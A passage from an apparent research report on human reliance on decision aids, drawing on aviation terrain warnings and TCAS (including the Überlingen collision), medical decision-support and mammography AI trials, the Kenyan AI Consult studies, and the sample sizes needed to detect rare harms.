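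The dermatology experiments also tested the order of judgements, and both the public and the physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. The physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice therefore depended partly on their having already thought about the case.

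But seeing the AI's answer first can be better if the AI is usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, before or after forming their own opinion. Clinicians who used the AI first scored 85%, and those who formed their own opinion first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%.

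Everett and colleagues did not report separate scores for right and wrong advice. With an AI this accurate, anything that moves clinicians towards its answers will tend to raise their average score. The trial is therefore compatible with the finding that making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice protects people when the AI is wrong.

Judging first took 57 seconds (9%) longer per case, though this too could be due to chance. Without the six clinicians who did not follow the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

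Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have anchored on the clinician's answers, which makes its agreement less informative. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer.

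### Training on the aid's errors

Training can expose people to an aid's errors before those errors matter. In the space capsule experiments, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip checks, so practising with an aid that sometimes fails should make people check more. But the students who searched for camouflaged soldiers came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them err. If trainees learn only that the aid can be wrong, they may become sceptical of all its advice.

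Practice with errors doesn't guarantee that people will recognise them. In the 2024 experiment, students learned after every mission whether the recommender had been right, so each saw about 50 wrong recommendations. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did worse with flawed advice despite a 20-hour course, but the study had no untrained group to show whether the course had helped.

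Training seems more likely to help operators tell right advice from wrong if it teaches where the aid goes wrong. For example, if an aid often misdiagnoses power supply faults, operators could practise on those faults until they learned to expect the errors. To test this, researchers could randomly assign staff to practise with an aid that makes no errors, one that makes errors at random, or one that makes errors in the kinds of case where the real aid fails. Some weeks later, they would measure how often each group accepted right and wrong advice on new cases.

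Unlike training, which is done once apart from refreshers, judging first adds time to every case. At 57 seconds per case, a clinician who used an aid for 2,000 cases a year would spend about 32 extra hours a year judging first, which is longer than the physicians' course.

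## Safety and performance after introduction in real workplaces

Most of the experiments on displays, explanations and training measured decisions on test cases. An organisation that introduces an aid may want less harm, fewer errors, a lower workload or higher output, and can get one without the others. Aviation has long records of serious harm because authorities investigate almost every airliner crash. Medicine has less complete records but far more randomised trials.

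### Terrain warnings

Engineers developed ground proximity warning systems because crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising how close it is. The early systems measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and warned the crew to pull up if it was shrinking dangerously fast. The FAA made the system compulsory on large American airliners after an airliner hit a ridge near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board.

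According to a widely repeated count, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the system existed and two a year in the mid-1970s. The system can't explain the whole drop, because the American rule had only just come into force by then. In the same decade, the FAA also gave controllers software that warned them of aircraft flying too low.

The early systems sensed only the ground directly below the aircraft, so they gave little warning of steep ground ahead. In 1995, a crew near Cali, Colombia, had about 12 seconds between the first warning and hitting a mountain. They pulled up but left the speed brakes out, and 159 people died. Later systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can give about a minute's warning.

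An earlier warning helps only if the crew believe it. In May 2012 a Russian airliner on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. The terrain warning system had first alerted the crew 38 seconds before impact. Indonesian investigators concluded that the captain had assumed the map was wrong and switched the warnings off. In their simulations, the aircraft cleared the mountain if the crew reacted within 24 seconds of the first warning.

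This is the kind of disuse that research on false alarms would predict, though one accident can't show how common it is.

### Collision avoidance

After mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots independently of air traffic control. TCAS first gives a traffic alert, which helps pilots find the other aircraft by eye. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off.

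*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses a manoeuvre. The system projects both aircraft's paths, then calculates what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical distance, then the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft far enough apart vertically. If both aircraft carry the system, they exchange data so that one climbs and the other descends.

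The evidence that TCAS can prevent collisions comes largely from simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters using the current version, 7.1. When both crews responded ideally to their advisories, the risk of a near mid-air collision was 1.59% of the risk without the system.

The accident record is also encouraging. According to Katz and colleagues, jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the rate of mid-air collisions per flight hour fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million hours. Total collisions therefore fell by a factor of about 12, even though airlines used part of the safety gain to add flights.

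It is unclear how much of this is due to TCAS. Airlines adopted it widely only from the mid-1990s, and throughout the period controllers also gained better radar, altitude data and their own conflict alerts. Katz and colleagues write that experts widely consider TCAS an important contributor. This is plausible given the simulations, but there is no way to observe the same decades without TCAS.

### The Überlingen collision

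On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, under the control of the Zurich centre. The onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) and the controller gave one of the crews opposite instructions. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

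| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: descend | TCAS: climb |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: increase descent | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: increase climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's pilots began to descend about two seconds after their advisory. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction. Their copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about either advisory, repeated his instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

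The controller noticed the conflict too late. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. BFU found that management had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen, so the collision followed the loss of that alert as well as the rejection of another aid.

The crew's choice was wrong but understandable under the rules in force. BFU found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national and company procedures based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* adds that the TCAS pilot guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions came first. One crew acting under contradictory rules is weak evidence that people are more likely to reject help from a machine than from a person,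 though laboratory studies have found this tendency.

Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in a similar incident in January 2001, and Japan's report on it came out eleven days after Überlingen. Both countries' investigators asked for a clear rule. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) amended its regulations so that an advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, likewise obliges pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control (*Resolution advisories*, 2025).

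The new rule changed what counts as appropriate reliance. Pilots no longer have to weigh the advisory against the controller's instruction, which they lack the time and information to do. Coordinated advisories also work best if each crew can count on the other to obey, because a pilot who overrides one for what seems a good reason may turn into the path of an aircraft that is following its own advisory.

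### How often pilots follow advisories

Pilots did not always comply with ICAO's rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), by two EUROCONTROL analysts, used a year of radar data from central and western Europe to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. It scored each response in two ways. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The lenient method allowed for the pilot's reaction time and for how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

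| Advisories followed correctly | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Lenient method | 55.0% | 53.7% |

By the lenient method, another 31% of pilots were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too slowly. The first edition of the study used only the strict method, and its summary, *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), reported that pilots flew in the opposite direction in 34% of advisories. According to the later edition, the strict method may overcount these responses. Radar data are also imprecise, because the tracking software updates only every four seconds.

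A rough calculation shows that pilots' behaviour now limits the benefit of TCAS far more than the system's logic does. If TCAS removes 98.4% of the collision risk when pilots follow its advisories and none when they don't, then 46% of the risk remains when they follow 55% of advisories. If weak responses work as well as correct ones, compliance is 86% and about 15% of the risk remains. Both figures are crude, because a response by only one of the aircraft also helps and a response in the wrong direction can make things worse.

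Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots fail to comply, but laboratory research suggests that one reason may be that pilots see some advisories as a nuisance. About two-thirds of the advisories told pilots to level off. These often occur when one aircraft is climbing and another is descending quickly towards assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart, and TCAS predicts a conflict although the controller has separated them correctly. A pilot who was about to level off anyway may think such an advisory is unnecessary.

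This explanation is incomplete, because compliance was worse for advisories to climb or descend, of which pilots correctly followed no more than a third by either method. Lack of practice may matter more for these advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots train for the more demanding advisories, which require them to cross the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

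The industry has begun monitoring and automating pilots' responses to advisories. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add measures based on the lenient method to a dashboard for its members in 2025. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. This should make responses faster and more accurate, but the system then does more than advise the pilot.

### Recommended care and hospital deaths

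In medicine, computerised reminders and warnings were meant to improve doctors' care and so patients' health. In 2020 Janice Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 controlled trials of computerised decision support involving about 1.2 million patients. The share of patients who received the recommended care, such as a vaccination or a test, rose by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). Results varied widely, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of ten points or more.

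Only 30 of the trials reported clinical results such as controlled blood pressure, and the median gain in those trials was 0.3 points. Researchers measure recommended care as a substitute for patients' health because it changes sooner and more often, but the measure is useful only to the extent that the care improves their health. A reminder may also prompt care for patients who would have done well without it.

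In 2005 Yong Han and colleagues reported on deaths among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital before and after it introduced computerised ordering, the software that carries most drug alerts. In the 13 months before, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were about three times as high in the later period.

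When the hospital introduced the system, staff could no longer order drugs before a child arrived and was registered, entering an order took longer, and the hospital moved its drug stock to a central pharmacy. The delays may have been deadly for very sick children, even if every recommendation on the screen was right. This fits Dekker and Woods's argument that a computer changes the work around the task it takes over.

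A children's hospital in Seattle introduced the same software but found no rise in deaths in its intensive care unit. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that adjusted mortality at a children's hospital in Stanford fell by 20% after computerised ordering began (confidence interval about 1% to 40%).

All three studies compared one period with another at a single hospital. Patients, staffing and treatments change over time, so neither the rise in mortality in Pittsburgh nor the fall at Stanford can be attributed to the software with confidence. Together, the studies are better evidence against the idea that ordering software has the same effect on mortality at every hospital.

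### The MASAI mammography trial

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems because both groups are studied over the same period. Sweden's MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so it was both a decision aid and a way of allocating work.

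*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial for 105,934 women. The trial aimed to show that AI support could save work without missing more cancers. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

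| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Large interval cancers (over 2 cm or locally advanced) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do. It did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, contrary to AusDoc's headline.

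Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and its rise was statistically significant. In an earlier report from the trial, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338/420 (80%) with AI and 262/355 (74%) without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer cancers appearing afterwards.

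Some of the extra cancers might have become dangerous years later, while others might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish between them. Later screening rounds could help. Breast cancer deaths would be the most direct evidence, but they take many years to accumulate.

The effect on workload is much clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work. Lead author Jessie Gommers, quoted in AJMC, suggests that radiologists could use the time for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. A hospital should count this potential gain in output separately. If managers instead asked radiologists to read mammograms faster, the trial's safety results might no longer apply.

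Laboratory work on automation bias, such as Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with mammograms, gave reasons to expect worse results from MASAI, where a wrongly low AI score also removed the second reader. But the suggestions given to readers in the laboratory were often wrong, and a screening product that erred as often would be unlikely to reach a trial. MASAI shows only that the AI's mistakes did not outweigh its benefits, not that radiologists resisted them.

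### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its decision support tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red alert must be acknowledged before the visit can continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians.

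Doctors who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated a sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14.

Getting clinicians to act on the advice took several attempts. An earlier version gave advice only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions, so Penda made the checks automatic. In testing, the tool gave too many red alerts for gaps in patients' histories, so the developers relaxed the threshold. They also added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. When the tool was slow in busy clinics, engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

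Even then, the compulsory pop-up made little difference at first to whether clinicians resolved the problems it flagged. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and compared clinicians who saw the alerts with the other half, for whom the software ran invisibly. The share was initially 35% to 40% in both groups.

Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to explain the tool and coach others. Managers told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Engineers improved the software during the same weeks, so coaching may not explain the whole change. Most laboratory research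 on reliance varies what appears on the screen, but here the behaviour of managers and colleagues seems to have mattered at least as much.

Korom and colleagues measured errors only in the written record, which is a weakness because a clinician can clear an alert by writing a fuller note instead of treating the patient differently. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

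A clinician who took a green result from the tool as proof of good care would also often have been mistaken. When the tool's last check of the diagnosis was green, raters still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of cases, and the corresponding figure for treatment was 33.6%. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement between the raters and the model.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. More than 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

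### The randomised follow-up

Four days after that study ended, a larger research group began a trial designed around patients' health. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced that it would test whether AI could reduce missed diagnoses and spare patients repeat visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results for 9,347 patients. The researchers randomly assigned the patients' 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool.

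| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Average spending on antibiotics | $3.71 | $3.85 |

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23% lower (confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction changed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics; one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the comparison group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The trial makes a large effect on short-term treatment failure unlikely.

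The records improved again. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Patients' health could stay roughly the same despite better records because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the tool. Most errors in primary care evidently cause no harm that shows within two weeks.

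Some benefits may also take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a murmur in an infant's heart and, prompted by AI Consult, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Missing such a defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days, so a short trial could overlook this kind of benefit. A single case can't show how often the tool helps.

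Clinicians still used the advice poorly. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts thought the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, which used coaching and rankings, the trial added no incentives or enforcement to promote use of the tool.

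This is under-reliance, as in the experiments where people gave good advice too little weight. GPT-4o is far behind current systems, which might find problems that it missed. But if clinicians fully follow only a fifth of the alerts when most are sound, better alerts alone will achieve only part of their potential benefit.

The trial found no serious harm from the tool, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. The model cost only about four cents per patient. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient, although the share of feverish patients who received antibiotics did not clearly change.

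Penda had decided to keep the tool before these results appeared. After the 2025 study, Korom told TIME that the findings had changed the standard of care Penda expected, and that it probably wouldn't want its clinicians to work entirely without the tool. That may be reasonable for a cheap aid that improves records and seems safe. But Penda based its decision on evidence about errors rather than harm. This is probably common, since errors are what an organisation can measure in a few months.

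### How many cases a rare harm requires

The lack of clear effects on harm in these trials is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a harm affects a share p₁ of cases without an aid and p₂ with it. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Harm without the aid | Cases per group if the aid halves it | Cases per group if the aid cuts it by a quarter |
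|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 430 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 2,300 | 10,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 2.2 million |

To detect the same proportional reduction in a harm that is ten times rarer, a trial needs roughly ten times as many participants. The Kenyan trial had about 4,700 patients in each group, and treatment failure affected about one in 50. This was enough to detect a halving of treatment failure but not a reduction by a quarter. Death or hospital admission affected 17 of 4,654 patients in the control group, and detecting a reduction by a quarter would take about 60,000 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues similarly cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events took more than 100,000 patients in total. The Swedish trial would have needed about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as it had, to confirm a 12% reduction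 in interval cancers.

The formula assumes independent cases, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees m patients and the correlation between their results is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With about 91 patients per clinician, as in Kenya, even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles it.

Airliner collisions are too rare for a trial. At one collision per 650 million flight hours and about 75 million hours a year, the world can expect one roughly every nine years. If no event occurs in n hours, the true rate is probably below 3/n. By this rule, airlines would have to fly 3.9 billion hours without a collision to show that a new system had halved the rate, which would take 52 years. Aircraft, training and air traffic control would also have changed by then.

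Regulators therefore rely on simulation and on substitutes such as near misses and compliance with advisories. These are most convincing when their link to harm is direct and well understood. The positions and velocities of two aircraft largely determine whether a climb prevents a collision, but a better note in a patient's record may not improve the patient's health. Where harm is common enough to count, an organisation with many sites can introduce the aid at them in random order and use the sites still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it. This gives better evidence than comparing one year with the next.
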